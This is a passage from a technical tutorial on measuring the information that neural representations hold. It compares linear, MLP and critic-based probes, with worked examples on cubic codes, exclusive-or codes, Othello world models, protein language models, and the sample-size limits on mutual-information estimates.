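None of these terms can be negative. The curve term is positive when the average of Y given z is not a linear function of z. The spread term is positive when the variance of Y changes with z, because the logarithm of an average is larger than the average of the logarithms. The shape term is positive when the noise around the average is not Gaussian. In the earlier example with two-band noise, the shape term is 2.3 bits and the other two are zero.

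The gap is zero exactly when the conditional mean is linear and the residual is Gaussian with constant variance. Z can have any distribution. For example, if Z is +1 or −1 and Y is Z plus Gaussian noise, neither variable is Gaussian, but the gap is zero and the Gaussian formula minus J(Y) gives the mutual information exactly.

A neural regression scored by R² can remove only the curve term. To remove the other two, a probe has to output a distribution whose width and shape can change with z.

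For a linear softmax probe, the gap is zero exactly when the log-odds between any two classes are linear in z. This is the case when z has a Gaussian distribution within each class, with the same covariance for every class.

### A curved code

Let Y be a standard Gaussian, let W be Y plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1/15, and let the representation be Z = W³.

1. W has variance $\sigma^2 = 16/15$, and its squared correlation with Y is 15/16. Y and W are jointly Gaussian, so the Gaussian formula is exact and gives $-\frac{1}{2}\log_2(1/16) = 2$ bits.
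2. Cubing is reversible, so Z holds the same 2 bits about Y as W does.
3. The best prediction of Y from W is $\frac{15}{16}W$, so the covariance of Y and W³ is $\frac{15}{16}\mathbb{E}[W^4]$, or $\frac{15}{16}\cdot 3\sigma^4$. The variance of W³ is $\mathbb{E}[W^6] = 15\sigma^6$.
4. The linear R² is the squared covariance divided by the two variances: $\left(\frac{15}{16}\right)^2 \cdot \frac{9\sigma^8}{15\sigma^6} = \frac{15}{16}\cdot 0.6 = 0.5625$.
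5. The linear estimate is $-\frac{1}{2}\log_2(0.4375)$, or 0.60 bits.

Y is Gaussian, so 0.60 bits is a valid lower bound, but it is 1.40 bits below the true value of 2 bits. The whole gap comes from the curve term. The linear prediction's squared error is 7/16, seven times the 1/16 that remains when W is known, and $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 7 \approx 1.40$. A probe that first takes the cube root of Z recovers W, reaches an R² of 15/16 and gets all 2 bits. An MLP regression can come close by learning an approximate cube root.

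Reducing the noise in W barely improves the linear probe. As the noise approaches zero, the mutual information grows without limit, but the linear R² rises only to 0.6 and the linear estimate to 0.66 bits.

Real activations have thousands of coordinates, which gives a linear probe more ways to recover the target. If one coordinate held W³ and another held W, the ridge probe would put its weight on W and there would be no gap. The gap depends on whether any weighted sum of the coordinates follows the target, and in some trained networks none does. Besides the circles and spirals mentioned earlier, Lee and colleagues list a recurrent network that encodes a token's position in concentric layers.

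### A combination code

Let A and B be two independent fair coin flips, coded as 0 and 1, and let Z be the pair (A, B). The target Y is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if A and B differ and 0 if they match. Z determines Y, so the mutual information between them is 1 bit.

Y is 1 half the time whether A is 0 or 1, so Y is uncorrelated with A, and by the same argument with B. The best linear prediction is therefore the constant ½, R² is zero, and the linear estimate is 0 bits. Changing the loss doesn't help, because the best softmax probe with no hidden layer also assigns a probability of ½ to every case. Inspecting the coordinates one at a time doesn't help either, because neither A nor B alone gives any information about Y.

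A linear probe can compute the exclusive-or of A and B if it is also given the product AB, because the exclusive-or equals A + B − 2AB. An MLP with two hidden units can also compute it. The image model in the first section is an example from a trained network. It encoded quadratically which features belong to the same object, so products of coordinates contained information that a linear probe missed.

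A linear estimate is exactly zero only when the inputs are perfectly balanced. Suppose B is 1 in 70% of cases and A is still fair. Then Y is 1 with probability 0.3 when A is 1 and 0.7 when A is 0. The linear R² rises to 0.16, and a linear softmax probe gives 0.12 bits, although the code is the same and the mutual information is still 1 bit. A probe's score on a combination code therefore depends on the mix of inputs in the dataset. Two researchers who study the same model on different text could reach different conclusions about whether the feature is there.

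### A code in the spread

In the next example, Z is a fair coin flip. Given Z, Y is Gaussian with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1 if Z is 0 or 10 if Z is 1. For example, a representation might hold this kind of information if it recorded how volatile a price was but not which way it would move.

The best prediction of Y is 0 for both values of Z, so every regression that predicts the mean of Y has an R² of zero. A neural regression does no better than ridge here, because every function of a two-valued Z is linear.

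Z does hold information about Y, because it changes the probability that Y is further than 2.5 from zero. That probability is 1.2% when the standard deviation is 1 and 80% when it is 10, which averages to 41%. The entropy of this event is 0.98 bits, and knowing Z reduces it to 0.41 bits on average. Because the event is a function of Y, the difference of 0.57 bits is a lower bound on the mutual information between Y and Z. Numerical integration over the full distribution gives a mutual information of about 0.63 bits.

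The gap here is 1.17 bits, all of it in the spread term. The gap exceeds the mutual information because the non-Gaussianity of Y is 0.54 bits, which makes ridge's guaranteed bound −0.54 bits rather than 0.

A probe that outputs a variance as well as a mean would recover all 0.63 bits, and so would a softmax over sufficiently narrow bins of Y. Neither needs a hidden layer. A researcher who has already fitted a regression can check for this kind of code with little extra work by testing whether Z predicts the squared residuals on held-out data. If it does, the spread of Y depends on Z, and R² leaves that information out.

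### Othello and the choice of labels

The best-known case of a code that looked nonlinear comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 tiles, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of legal moves, without showing it a board. They then trained probes to predict from its activations whether each tile was black, white or empty.

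Linear probes did badly, with error rates that never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% on an untrained copy of the network with random weights. An MLP probe reduced the error to 1.7% on the trained network, but on the untrained one it was hardly better than a linear probe. Li and colleagues concluded that if the model represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) took the same model but labelled each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. With these labels, a linear probe got 99.6% of tiles right.

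| Study | Labels | Probe | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | black, white, empty | linear | 20.4% |
| Li and colleagues | black, white, empty | MLP | 1.7% |
| Nanda and colleagues | black, white, empty | linear | 25.0% |
| Nanda and colleagues | black, white, empty | MLP | 1.3% |
| Nanda and colleagues | mine, yours, empty | linear | 0.4% |

The two papers' figures for the linear colour probe differ by almost five points, but both are far above 0.4%.

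The colour of a disc is again an exclusive-or, here of its owner and whose turn it is, because "mine" means black on odd moves and white on even moves. A direction that separates the owners points towards black on half the moves and towards white on the rest, so its correlation with colour largely cancels when averaged over a game.

The size of the linear error fits this explanation. About 53% of tiles are empty in the data of Li and colleagues. A probe that recognised every empty tile and guessed the colour of the rest at random would be right about 76% of the time, and the linear colour probes were right 75% and 80% of the time. If the two colours are equally common, the state of a tile has an entropy of 1.47 bits. Knowing only whether the tile is empty provides 1.00 bit, so the linear probe misses roughly half a bit per tile because of the choice of labels.

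To test whether the model's computation uses the ownership direction found by the linear probe, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations to change the owner of a disc, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors was 0.10, compared with 2.72 without the intervention and 0.12 with an earlier, more complicated method based on an MLP probe. Some of the model's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier moves, also attended only to every second move, as one would expect if the model tracks players rather than colours. The finding does not depend on a deep network, since *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear probes of the first layer are about as accurate in a one-layer Othello model as in an eight-layer one.

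A researcher could not have found the change of labels by transforming the target alone, because it depends on the move number. But a linear colour probe trained only on odd moves would have worked, since the two sets of labels match on those moves. When an MLP beats a linear probe by a wide margin, it is worth splitting the data by an obvious variable, such as position or whose turn it is, and fitting the linear probe to each part.

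Lee and colleagues argue from this and similar cases that the claim "the model represents this linearly" can be tested only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. The same caution applies to the claim that a model does not represent something linearly. The MLP's advantage in the first study was real, but it was specific to the labels black and white.

### When no transformation of either variable is enough

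The right transformation makes both the cubic code and the Othello code linear, but this approach does not always work. Painsky and Tishby (2017), in *Gaussian Lower Bound for the Information Bottleneck Limit*, asked how much of the mutual information between two variables can be turned into correlation by transforming each variable separately, and gave an example where most of it cannot be.

Y is a standard Gaussian. Half the time, Z is Y plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The other half, Z is an unrelated Gaussian centred at 10 with a standard deviation of 1. The two halves hardly overlap, so you can tell from Z which half it came from. The near-perfect copy carries 3.33 bits about Y and the unrelated half carries none, so the mutual information is 1.66 bits.

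Painsky and Tishby tried several transformations and applied the Gaussian formula to the resulting correlation:

| Transformation | Correlation | Gaussian formula, bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.098 | 0.007 |
| Make each variable Gaussian separately | 0.288 | 0.063 |
| Shift the unrelated half of Z to be centred at 0 | 0.497 | 0.204 |
| Their alternating method | 0.66 | 0.411 |
| Upper limit for any pair of transformations | 0.703 | 0.49 |

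Making each variable Gaussian separately worked as a fix in the astrophysics paper from the previous section, but here it leaves the estimate near zero. The mapping keeps the values of Z in order, so the related half becomes the lower part of a bell curve and the unrelated half becomes the upper part, and a straight line through both fits neither.

The alternating method starts from a random transformation of one variable, predicts it from the other variable, and reshapes the prediction to be Gaussian. It then does the same in the opposite direction, and keeps alternating until the correlation stops rising. The method can get stuck in a local optimum, so it was run from several starting points. Its result comes fairly close to the upper limit, but that limit is less than a third of the true value.

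Most of the information Z carries about Y is in how the spread of Y changes with Z. When Z is near 0, it determines Y to within about 0.1, but when Z is near 10, Y varies as much as a standard Gaussian variable. Even with unlimited data, a neural regression leaves about half the variance of Y unexplained on average, which gives 0.49 bits. The changing spread accounts for the other 1.17 bits. A probe that outputs both a mean and a variance would recover all 1.66 bits, because Y is Gaussian at any given z.

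Shifting the unrelated half of Z so that both halves are centred at 0 raises the linear estimate from 0.063 to 0.204 bits but lowers the true mutual information from 1.66 to 0.95 bits, because one can no longer reliably tell the halves apart. A network layer could do the same to its input, so a linear estimate can rise from one layer to the next even when information is lost.

### Evidence from trained models

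Something similar seems to happen in the 24-layer multilingual speech model that Choi and colleagues studied in 2023, in experiments that included a comparison described in the first section. Each layer is computed from the one before, so the information about which word was spoken cannot increase with depth. Yet the linear estimate of this information rose to a peak in the middle layers and then fell. When they fine-tuned the remaining layers as a much larger probe, the estimates were higher at every layer and dropped steeply only near the end, where few layers were left to fine-tune. At the five layers where they also trained an MLP probe, its estimate lay between the other two.

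Choi and colleagues conclude that the later layers keep the word information in a nonlinear form that the linear probe underestimates. The ordering supports this, since all three estimates are lower bounds and the highest is closest to the truth. But they made the vectors for their probes by averaging the activations over time, which can discard information. The later layers of a speech model normally work on the whole sequence, so part of fine-tuning's advantage may come from information that the averaged vector no longer holds. This problem does not affect the comparison between the MLP and the linear probe.

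The peak also depended on the task. It did not appear when the target was the phoneme, and for words it shrank as the test was restricted to more common words. So the approximation gap at a given layer depends on the task as well as the layer.

In language models, the gap varies even between facts that seem similar. Lee and colleagues review two relevant studies. Hernandez and colleagues (2024) tried to use a linear map to predict a model's representation of an object from its representation of the related subject. This worked well for countries and their capitals but not for companies and their chief executives, although the models had learned both. Merullo and colleagues (2025) found that linear maps tend to work for pairs that appear together often in the training data and to fail for rarer ones. It is still an open question why training produces this pattern.

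A linear probe can also score poorly for reasons other than an approximation gap. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) studied probes that detect whether a text refers to, for example, a man or a woman. It measured AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other (0.5 is chance). Across six language models and four attributes, linear probes had an AUC of 1.000 when every text contained an explicit marker such as "man" or "woman". When only 30% of the texts contained a marker and the rest had random labels, the AUC fell to 0.67–0.73.

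This drop can occur without a nonlinear code. Hai and Li prove that if the marked texts form two Gaussian clouds of equal covariance, with the unmarked texts halfway between them, no probe can beat the best linear one on AUC. For well-separated clouds and 30% marked texts, the limit is 0.755. The score is low mainly because the activations contain little information about the label. They reveal it for 30% of the texts and not at all for the rest, so the mutual information is 0.3 bits out of a possible 1.

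They also analysed a case where a linear probe should fail, with two classes on the surface of a sphere. A linear probe depends on the straight-line distance between the classes, which cannot exceed the sphere's diameter, while the distance along the surface can be up to π/2 times as long. In principle, a probe that used the surface distance could separate the classes better. In their simulations with noise in all directions, however, even a detector given the exact sphere scored 0.934, compared with 0.933 for the linear probe, because the noise also blurred positions along the surface. A curved arrangement creates an approximation gap only if the noise leaves the extra information intact.

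MLP probes mostly did worse than linear probes on the activations of the six real models. Across 72 comparisons, the linear probe's AUC was higher by a median of 0.015, and the MLP was ahead by more than 0.005 in only four. Three of those four were on BERT, the model whose linear probes were furthest below the theoretical limit. Hai and Li attribute the MLP's deficit to the variance that comes from training each probe on only 300 texts. An MLP of this kind can represent nearly anything the linear probe can, so with unlimited data it should not have done worse.

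## Limited data: why a neural probe can report less than ridge, and either too much

When an MLP probe does worse than a linear probe on the same activations, it is usually because there is too little data, since the MLP has more to learn from the same examples. The information lost this way is called the estimation gap, and it lowers the held-out estimates of both kinds of probe. Scoring a probe on its own training data or reporting the best of many test results raises the estimate, and either can push it above the true mutual information.

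### Two gaps

Fitting a probe on a finite training set gives some member $\hat q$ of its family, which is rarely the best one. If H(Y) is known, the expected held-out estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{estimate}] = I(Y;Z) - \text{approximation gap} - \text{estimation gap}$$

The estimation gap is the extra divergence, beyond the approximation gap, from using $\hat q$ instead of the best member of the family, averaged over training sets:

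$$\text{estimation gap} = \mathbb{E}[D(p\|\hat q)] - \min_q \mathbb{E}[D(p\|q)]$$

It cannot be negative, because $\hat q$ belongs to the family. For a neural network it also includes any failure of training to find a good fit that the data would have supported. (The worked examples below use a Gaussian target, so the Gaussian formula needs no correction for J(Y).)

A larger family has a smaller approximation gap and usually a larger estimation gap. The estimation gap shrinks as the sample size n grows, but the approximation gap stays the same, so more data can reverse the ranking of two probes. For linear regression, we can calculate the estimation gap exactly.

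### Half a bit from noise

Suppose Y is unrelated to Z, which has d coordinates. Least squares will still partly fit the training targets. After centring, the n training targets form a vector in a space of n − 1 dimensions, and the regression fits the part of that vector that lies in the d dimensions spanned by the activations. The training R² is this part's share of the vector's squared length, which averages d/(n − 1). With 4,096 coordinates and 8,192 examples, R² averages 0.50, and the Gaussian formula gives half a bit of information when the true value is zero.

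On new data, the same weights add error. For a correct linear model with p weights and noise variance σ², *A rigorous introduction to linear models* (2021) derives an expected training error of $(1 - p/n)\sigma^2$ and an error on new data of roughly $(1 + p/n)\sigma^2$. The second expression is accurate only when p is much smaller than n. An exact result for Gaussian activations, which Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, credit to Breiman and Freedman, is that fitting d weights multiplies the residual variance by

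$$1 + \frac{d}{n-d-1}$$

In the example, this factor is 2, so the held-out R² is −1 and the formula gives −0.50 bits. The same regression on the same noise gives +0.50 bits on its training data and −0.50 bits on new data.

Because the factor multiplies the residual variance, the loss in bits is the same for strong and weak relationships. With 1,000 coordinates it is:

| Training examples | Bits lost |
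|---|---|
| 1,100 | 1.74 |
| 1,500 | 0.79 |
| 2,000 | 0.50 |
| 5,000 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 |

When d is n − 1, n or n + 1, the expected error is infinite. When d is larger, many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and the usual choice is the set with the smallest sum of squares. Belkin and colleagues prove that the error then falls again as d increases, but the estimate can still be very poor. With 4,096 independent Gaussian coordinates, 1,000 examples and a linear relationship that carries 1 bit, their formula gives an error that corresponds to an estimate of 0.08 bits.

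These losses assume Gaussian activations. *Designing for Prediction* (Tipton, 2026) derives the expected error for any fixed set of inputs from each example's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the example pulls the fit towards itself. The leverages add up to d + 1, and the added error is smallest when they are all equal. With 10 skewed predictors and 100 examples, the added error was about a third larger than with equal leverages, and when the predictors were also correlated it nearly doubled. An increase of a third would raise the loss for 1,000 coordinates and 2,000 examples from 0.50 to 0.61 bits. Sparse activations, which are near zero for most inputs and large for a few, may well make the leverages uneven too.

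### How the ranking reverses

Let Z have 50 coordinates. With unlimited data, a linear probe reaches an R² of 0.5, and a probe that also uses all squares and pairwise products of the coordinates reaches 0.6. The second probe is a regression on 1,325 features. If we treat these features as independent Gaussians, which is a simplification, the formula from Belkin and colleagues gives the expected results of both probes:

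| Training examples | Linear probe, bits | Quadratic probe, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.48 | −0.12 |
| 6,400 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 20,000 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0.66 |

A researcher who compared the two with 2,000 examples might conclude that the products add nothing, although they add 0.16 bits with unlimited data. The crossing point depends heavily on the number of coordinates, d, because 50 coordinates have 1,275 squares and products, while 4,096 have 8.4 million.

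An MLP does not fit a separate weight to every product, so there is no equally exact formula for it. But the same trade-off probably explains the headline-date results in the first section, where an MLP gave 0.45 bits and ridge gave 0.60 for the smallest Llama-2 model. A network with 4,096 inputs and 256 hidden units has about a million weights, but there were only 28,389 headlines.

### What the ridge penalty changes

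The ridge penalty shrinks the weights towards zero, which makes the predictions less sensitive to noise in the training data but also biases them. Tipton calculates the best compromise for standardised coordinates whose true weights come independently from one distribution centred on zero. If R² is the value a linear probe would reach with unlimited data, the best penalty is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{d\,(1-R^2)}{R^2}$$

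A penalised regression then has about the same error as an unpenalised one with fewer coordinates. This effective number is $\sum_j s_j/(s_j+\lambda)$, where the $s_j$ are the eigenvalues of $A^\top A$, which measure how much the activations vary in each independent direction. Directions with little variation count for almost nothing. For 1,000 uncorrelated Gaussian coordinates, 2,000 examples and a true R² of 0.5, the best penalty is 1,000 and the effective number is about 590. Tipton's formulas give these expected estimates:

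| Unlimited data, bits | Least squares, bits | Ridge at best penalty, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | −0.42 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 1.66 | 1.16 | 1.22 |

Ridge helps most when the relationship is weak, because it can shrink the weights almost to zero and so avoid a large negative estimate. It still misses half the information in the second row.

The best penalty varies widely. With 4,096 standardised coordinates, it is about 1,400 for an R² of 0.75 and about 37,000 for an R² of 0.1, so a search that stopped at 1,000 would miss both. In Tipton's simulations, cross-validation usually chose a penalty close to the formula's and gave an R² that was 0.016 higher on average. A penalty that was too large reduced R² more than one that was too small by the same factor.

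The ridge estimate depends on the scale of the coordinates because the penalty applies to the size of the weights. Suppose one coordinate is a copy of the target, scaled to a standard deviation of 0.01, and the other coordinates are unrelated to the target and have a standard deviation of 1. Using the copy requires a weight of 100. With 2,000 examples and a penalty of 1,000, the ridge weight is only about 0.02% of that, and the estimate is close to zero. If the copy is rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the ridge weight is two thirds of the weight required, and the estimate can be as high as 1.6 bits. Rescaling a coordinate doesn't change the mutual information or the least-squares estimate.

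Standardising every coordinate is a sensible default, but it can hurt when the target lies mainly along the highest-variance directions, because it also enlarges the others. A smaller penalty would also help with the small coordinate, but it would let in more noise from the rest. Comparisons between layers need particular care because their activations can differ in scale.

Some of the loss in an overfitted regression occurs only because the predictions vary too much. Tipton shows that the squared correlation between held-out predictions and targets is then higher than R². In the second row of the table, least squares has an R² of about 0 but a squared correlation of about 0.25, or 0.21 bits. For a Gaussian target, this estimate in bits is also a lower bound in expectation, by the argument about correlation in the second section. At the best ridge penalty, R² and the squared correlation are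 nearly equal.

### Memorisation, stopping and selection in MLP probes

An MLP with a million weights can often memorise the labels of several thousand training examples. If it is scored on those same examples, its estimate is close to H(Y) even when the activations are random numbers. Least squares also fits its training data exactly once d reaches n − 1, which makes the residuals zero and the Gaussian estimate infinite.

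Early stopping limits memorisation. The weights start small and grow during training, so stopping early keeps the network closer to a simple function, much as a penalty does. But choosing when to stop requires validation data, which leaves less for training, and a small validation set makes the stopping point noisy.

Results also vary with the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. Each seed's held-out estimate is a lower bound in expectation, so the average over several seeds is too. A researcher can also use the seed with the best validation score. Choosing the seed by test score is not valid, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

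Choosing the best layer on the test set also inflates the estimate. Suppose 32 layers hold the same information and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05 bits. The highest of the 32 estimates will be about 0.10 bits too high on average. In practice, the layers share a test set, so their errors are correlated and the bias is smaller. The bias affects ridge as much as an MLP.

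### An MLP that lost to logistic regression

Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, compared the two kinds of probe on inputs with known content. They were studying whether CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, encodes spatial relations such as "on" and "beneath". They trained probes to name a colour or relation in a caption, then changed that word and measured how often the probes named the new one, minus the rate expected by chance. As a baseline, they trained the same probes on vectors of word counts, which are sparse because most words do not appear in a given caption.

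| Input | Concept | Logistic regression | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | colour | 0.359 | 0.259 |
| Word counts | spatial relation | 0.359 | 0.218 |
| CLIP, layer 2 | spatial relation | 0.045 | 0.214 |
| CLIP, last layer | colour | 0.292 | 0.319 |
| CLIP, last layer | spatial relation | 0.066 | 0.086 |

On the word counts, the MLP scores well below the 95% intervals for logistic regression, which start at 0.315 for colour and 0.297 for relations. Both models had the same inputs, so a difference in information cannot explain the gap. The MLP had hidden layers of 256 and 128 units but only 1,196 captions to learn spatial relations from, a fifth of which were held out for early stopping.

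These scores are not in bits. The probes were trained only on original captions and tested on edited ones, so some of the MLP's deficit may come from how it handled the edits. The comparison also used a single split of the data. Even so, the same MLP was much better than logistic regression at layer 2 of CLIP and much worse on word counts, so neither probe is better for every input. If a study uses only an MLP, a nonlinear code can seem to hold more information than a linear one only because the linear code was harder for the MLP to learn.

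### An audit of neural critics

Neural critics have an estimation gap too, and experiments on protein language models show how large it can be. *ORBIT-FMIB* (Rahimimovassagh, Garibay and colleagues, 2026) studied which effects of mutations are kept from layer to layer in the activations of ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences. The effect of one mutation can depend on others, which biologists call epistasis. For four positions in a small protein, the paper divided the measured effects into those of single positions (order 1), pairs (order 2), triples (order 3) and all four together (order 4). It then trained critics to estimate how much information each layer held about each part, using 7,352 training, 245 validation and 613 test examples.

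At first, the model seemed to lose higher-order information in its later layers. The share of peak information remaining at the last layer was 0.107 lower for orders 3 and 4 than for orders 1 and 2. When the team repeated all 1,395 fits with the same code, data and seeds, the difference shrank to 0.017. With other ways of re-pairing the test examples, the share for orders 3 and 4 ranged from 0.011 lower to 0.015 higher than for orders 1 and 2. Only 23% of the critics stopped at the same training step as before. Individual estimates changed by 0.12 bits on average and by up to 0.99 bits.

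In the follow-up audit, whose results differed between two machines (see the first section), Rahimimovassagh and colleagues traced much of this instability to using a peak. Dividing by the highest of 31 noisy estimates makes the last layer look worse than it is, and the bias is larger where the estimates are noisier. Comparing the orders directly at a fixed layer gave much more stable results. The estimates still depended heavily on how the test examples were re-paired. With the same trained critics, switching from one re-pairing scheme to another raised the average estimate by 0.43 to 0.50 bits.

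#### A channel with a known answer

To find out whether the critics could measure information at all in such high dimensions, the audit tested them on artificial data:

$$Z = gYu + \eta$$

Here Y is a standard Gaussian, u is a fixed unit vector, and η is independent Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every coordinate. The mutual information is $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(1+g^2)$, or 0.85 bits (0.589 nats) for g = 1.5. Z had 4,096 or 5,120 coordinates, to match the activations of two other protein models, ProtT5 and ESM-1v, but the test used no real activations. The sample sizes were the same as before.

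The audit tried MINE, a variant that limits all of its scores to a fixed range (bounded MINE), and SMILE, which limits only the scores of re-paired examples. It also trained a critic on a single number, the projection of Z onto the true direction u. The averages over three simulated datasets, converted to bits, were:

| | 4,096 coordinates | 5,120 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| True mutual information | 0.85 | 0.85 |
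| MINE | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Bounded MINE | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| SMILE | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Critic given the direction | 0.84 | 0.79 |

The three ordinary critics recovered 20% to 29% of the information, and only 10% to 14% with a weaker signal worth 0.5 bits. Their estimates were stable across seeds and correctly ranked the stronger signal above the weaker one, so neither check would have revealed the shortfall. The critic given the direction recovered 98.7% of the information at 4,096 coordinates and 93.3% at 5,120.

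The control both supplied the right direction and reduced the input to one number. A critic with one input has far fewer weights to fit and far less noise to memorise. The ordinary critics may therefore have failed because they could not find the direction or because they overfitted their many inputs. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues point out that the control shows the information is recoverable but not why the ordinary critics missed it, and they did not vary the number of dimensions separately. Starting a critic at the true direction while keeping all 4,096 inputs would be another way to separate the two explanations.

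#### What a linear estimator would find

Because the channel is Gaussian, we can calculate what linear methods would find in it without being told the direction. By the formula for held-out error, ordinary least squares would give 0.26 bits at 4,096 coordinates and −0.01 at 5,120, which is no better than the critics. A simpler linear estimator does much better:

1. Multiply each training vector Z by its target Y and average the results. This gives the vector $gu$ plus noise with a squared length of about $d/n$.
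2. Project each new Z onto this vector. The part of the projection that depends on Y has a variance of about $g^4$, and the rest has a variance of about $g^2 + d/n$.
3. The squared correlation with Y is therefore about $g^4/(g^4+g^2+d/n)$, which is 0.64 at 4,096 coordinates and 0.63 at 5,120.
4. The Gaussian formula converts these to 0.74 and 0.72 bits.

Ridge approaches this direction, up to scale, as the penalty grows. So 7,352 examples are enough to recover about 85% of the information at either size, and the critics' shortfall was not inevitable. The linear estimator has an advantage because it assumes a linear relationship with equal noise in every direction, which is true here, while a critic has to learn this from the data.

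The audit also used ridge regression on the real protein activations. The mean held-out R² fell with the order of the interaction in all three models:

| Model | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | 0.983 | 0.962 | 0.914 | 0.824 |
| ESM-1v | 0.991 | 0.974 | 0.934 | 0.853 |
| ProtT5 | 0.983 | 0.961 | 0.919 | 0.846 |

These are averages over all layers after the input embedding. Unlike the critics, ridge gives the same estimate every time it is run on the same data. When the audit paired each target with the wrong example, R² never rose above 0.006, so the kind of overfitting that produces an estimate of half a bit from noise does not explain the result.

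The decline with order is harder to interpret. Higher-order effects may be noisier to measure, which would lower R² even if the model encoded them perfectly. The training and test examples also share some protein sequences, so the scores may overstate how well the probes would do on new ones. The Gaussian formula would turn an R² of 0.983 into 2.9 bits, twice MINE's 1.4 bits for order 1 at the last layer of ESM-2. Without J for these targets, the 2.9 bits could be too high.

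### A limit that grows with the logarithm of the sample size

The audit cites a theorem that limits how much information any method can guarantee from a finite sample. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) proves it for methods that compute a lower bound on mutual information from N pairs and are right at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution of the data. With at least 50 pairs, the bound is at most $2\ln N + 5$ nats at least 96% of the time.

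The proof constructs an impostor for any distribution with very many possible values:

1. Keep the most common values, a number proportional to N², exactly as they are.
2. Spread the remaining probability evenly over an equal number of other values.
3. In a sample of size N, these rare values almost never appear twice, under either the original or the impostor. The pattern of repeats therefore looks the same for both.
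4. The impostor has a limited number of values, so its entropy is at most about $2\ln N$ plus a constant. A valid bound has to stay below that for the impostor.
5. Since the method cannot tell the two apart, its bound has to stay equally low for the original.

Mutual information cannot exceed entropy, so the limit on what can be guaranteed for entropy also applies to mutual information. Dividing continuous variables into bins extends the limit to them. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) emphasises that the required sample size grows exponentially with the mutual information. Guaranteeing 100 bits would take about 10¹⁴ pairs.

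This limit does not explain the critics' results on the artificial channel. With 7,352 pairs, the limit is about 33 bits, and the critics fell short of 0.85 bits. The limit also does not matter for most probing targets. For example, the day of the week has an entropy of at most 2.81 bits, and 50 examples allow a bound of up to 18 bits.

For a discrete target whose entropy is known, a modest test set can give a useful lower bound on the information a representation holds about it. McAllester and Stratos note that if no loss can exceed F, the average loss over N independent test examples is within $F\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2N)}$ of its expected value with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose a probe of the weekday never assigns any day a probability below 0.001, so its loss never exceeds 10 bits. With 10,000 test examples, the margin at 95% confidence is 0.14 bits. If the days are balanced, their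 entropy is 2.81 bits, so a test cross-entropy of 0.5 bits implies that the representation holds at least 2.17 bits about the day, whatever the distribution of the activations.

An assumption about the distribution also removes the limit, because it rules out the impostors. McAllester and Stratos tested an estimator that fits one distribution to Y alone and another to Y given Z, then subtracts their cross-entropies. On 128 pairs of correlated Gaussian variables with a true mutual information of 106.3 nats, it gave 104.2. The training used 384,000 examples in total, for which the limit on guaranteed bounds is about 31 nats. InfoNCE gave 4.85 nats, its ceiling for a batch of 128. (They tuned each method's settings to bring its answer as close as possible to the known value, so these are best cases.)

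Such an estimate is not a guaranteed lower bound, because the cross-entropy of the distribution fitted to Y alone can overstate H(Y).

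## Total information and information a given reader can use

Whether a linear estimate is biased depends on what it is supposed to measure. For the cubic code described earlier, a linear probe gives 0.60 bits and the mutual information is 2 bits. The probe far underestimates the total information in the representation, but 0.60 bits is exactly how much a linear predictor can extract from it.

### Usable information

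Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, give this second quantity a general definition. Choose a family V of predictors. Each predictor outputs a probability distribution for Y, either from an activation vector z or from no input at all, written ∅. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference between the family's best losses without and with Z:

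$$I_V(Z\to Y) = \min_{f\in V}\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)] - \min_{f\in V}\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 f[Z](Y)]$$

If V contains every possible predictor, the two losses are H(Y) and H(Y|Z), and usable information equals mutual information. (A conditional version, which the next section uses, measures what Z adds to some other input.)

The family V must also satisfy a condition that Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. If a predictor in V can output some distribution for some z, V must also contain a predictor that outputs that distribution for every input. A linear softmax probe with an intercept meets the condition, because setting its weights to zero makes its prediction constant. The condition ensures that usable information is never negative, because a predictor can always ignore Z.

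The definition assumes unlimited data. For restricted families of predictors, Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of an estimate from a finite sample. For linear Gaussian predictors with small weights, the bound does not depend on the number of coordinates, but it is loose. With 10,000 examples, and with all activation vectors and targets of length at most 1, it guarantees at 95% confidence that the estimate is within 0.35 nats of the true value, which cannot exceed 0.5 nats.

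### Information created by processing

Computation on Z cannot increase its mutual information with Y (the data processing inequality), but it can increase Z's usable information about Y. Xu and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted with RSA, which anyone with the public key and unlimited computing power could decrypt. The plain and encrypted texts determine each other, so they have the same mutual information with the message's topic. But if V is a family of ordinary language-processing programs, the encrypted text has almost no usable information about the topic, and decrypting it creates some.

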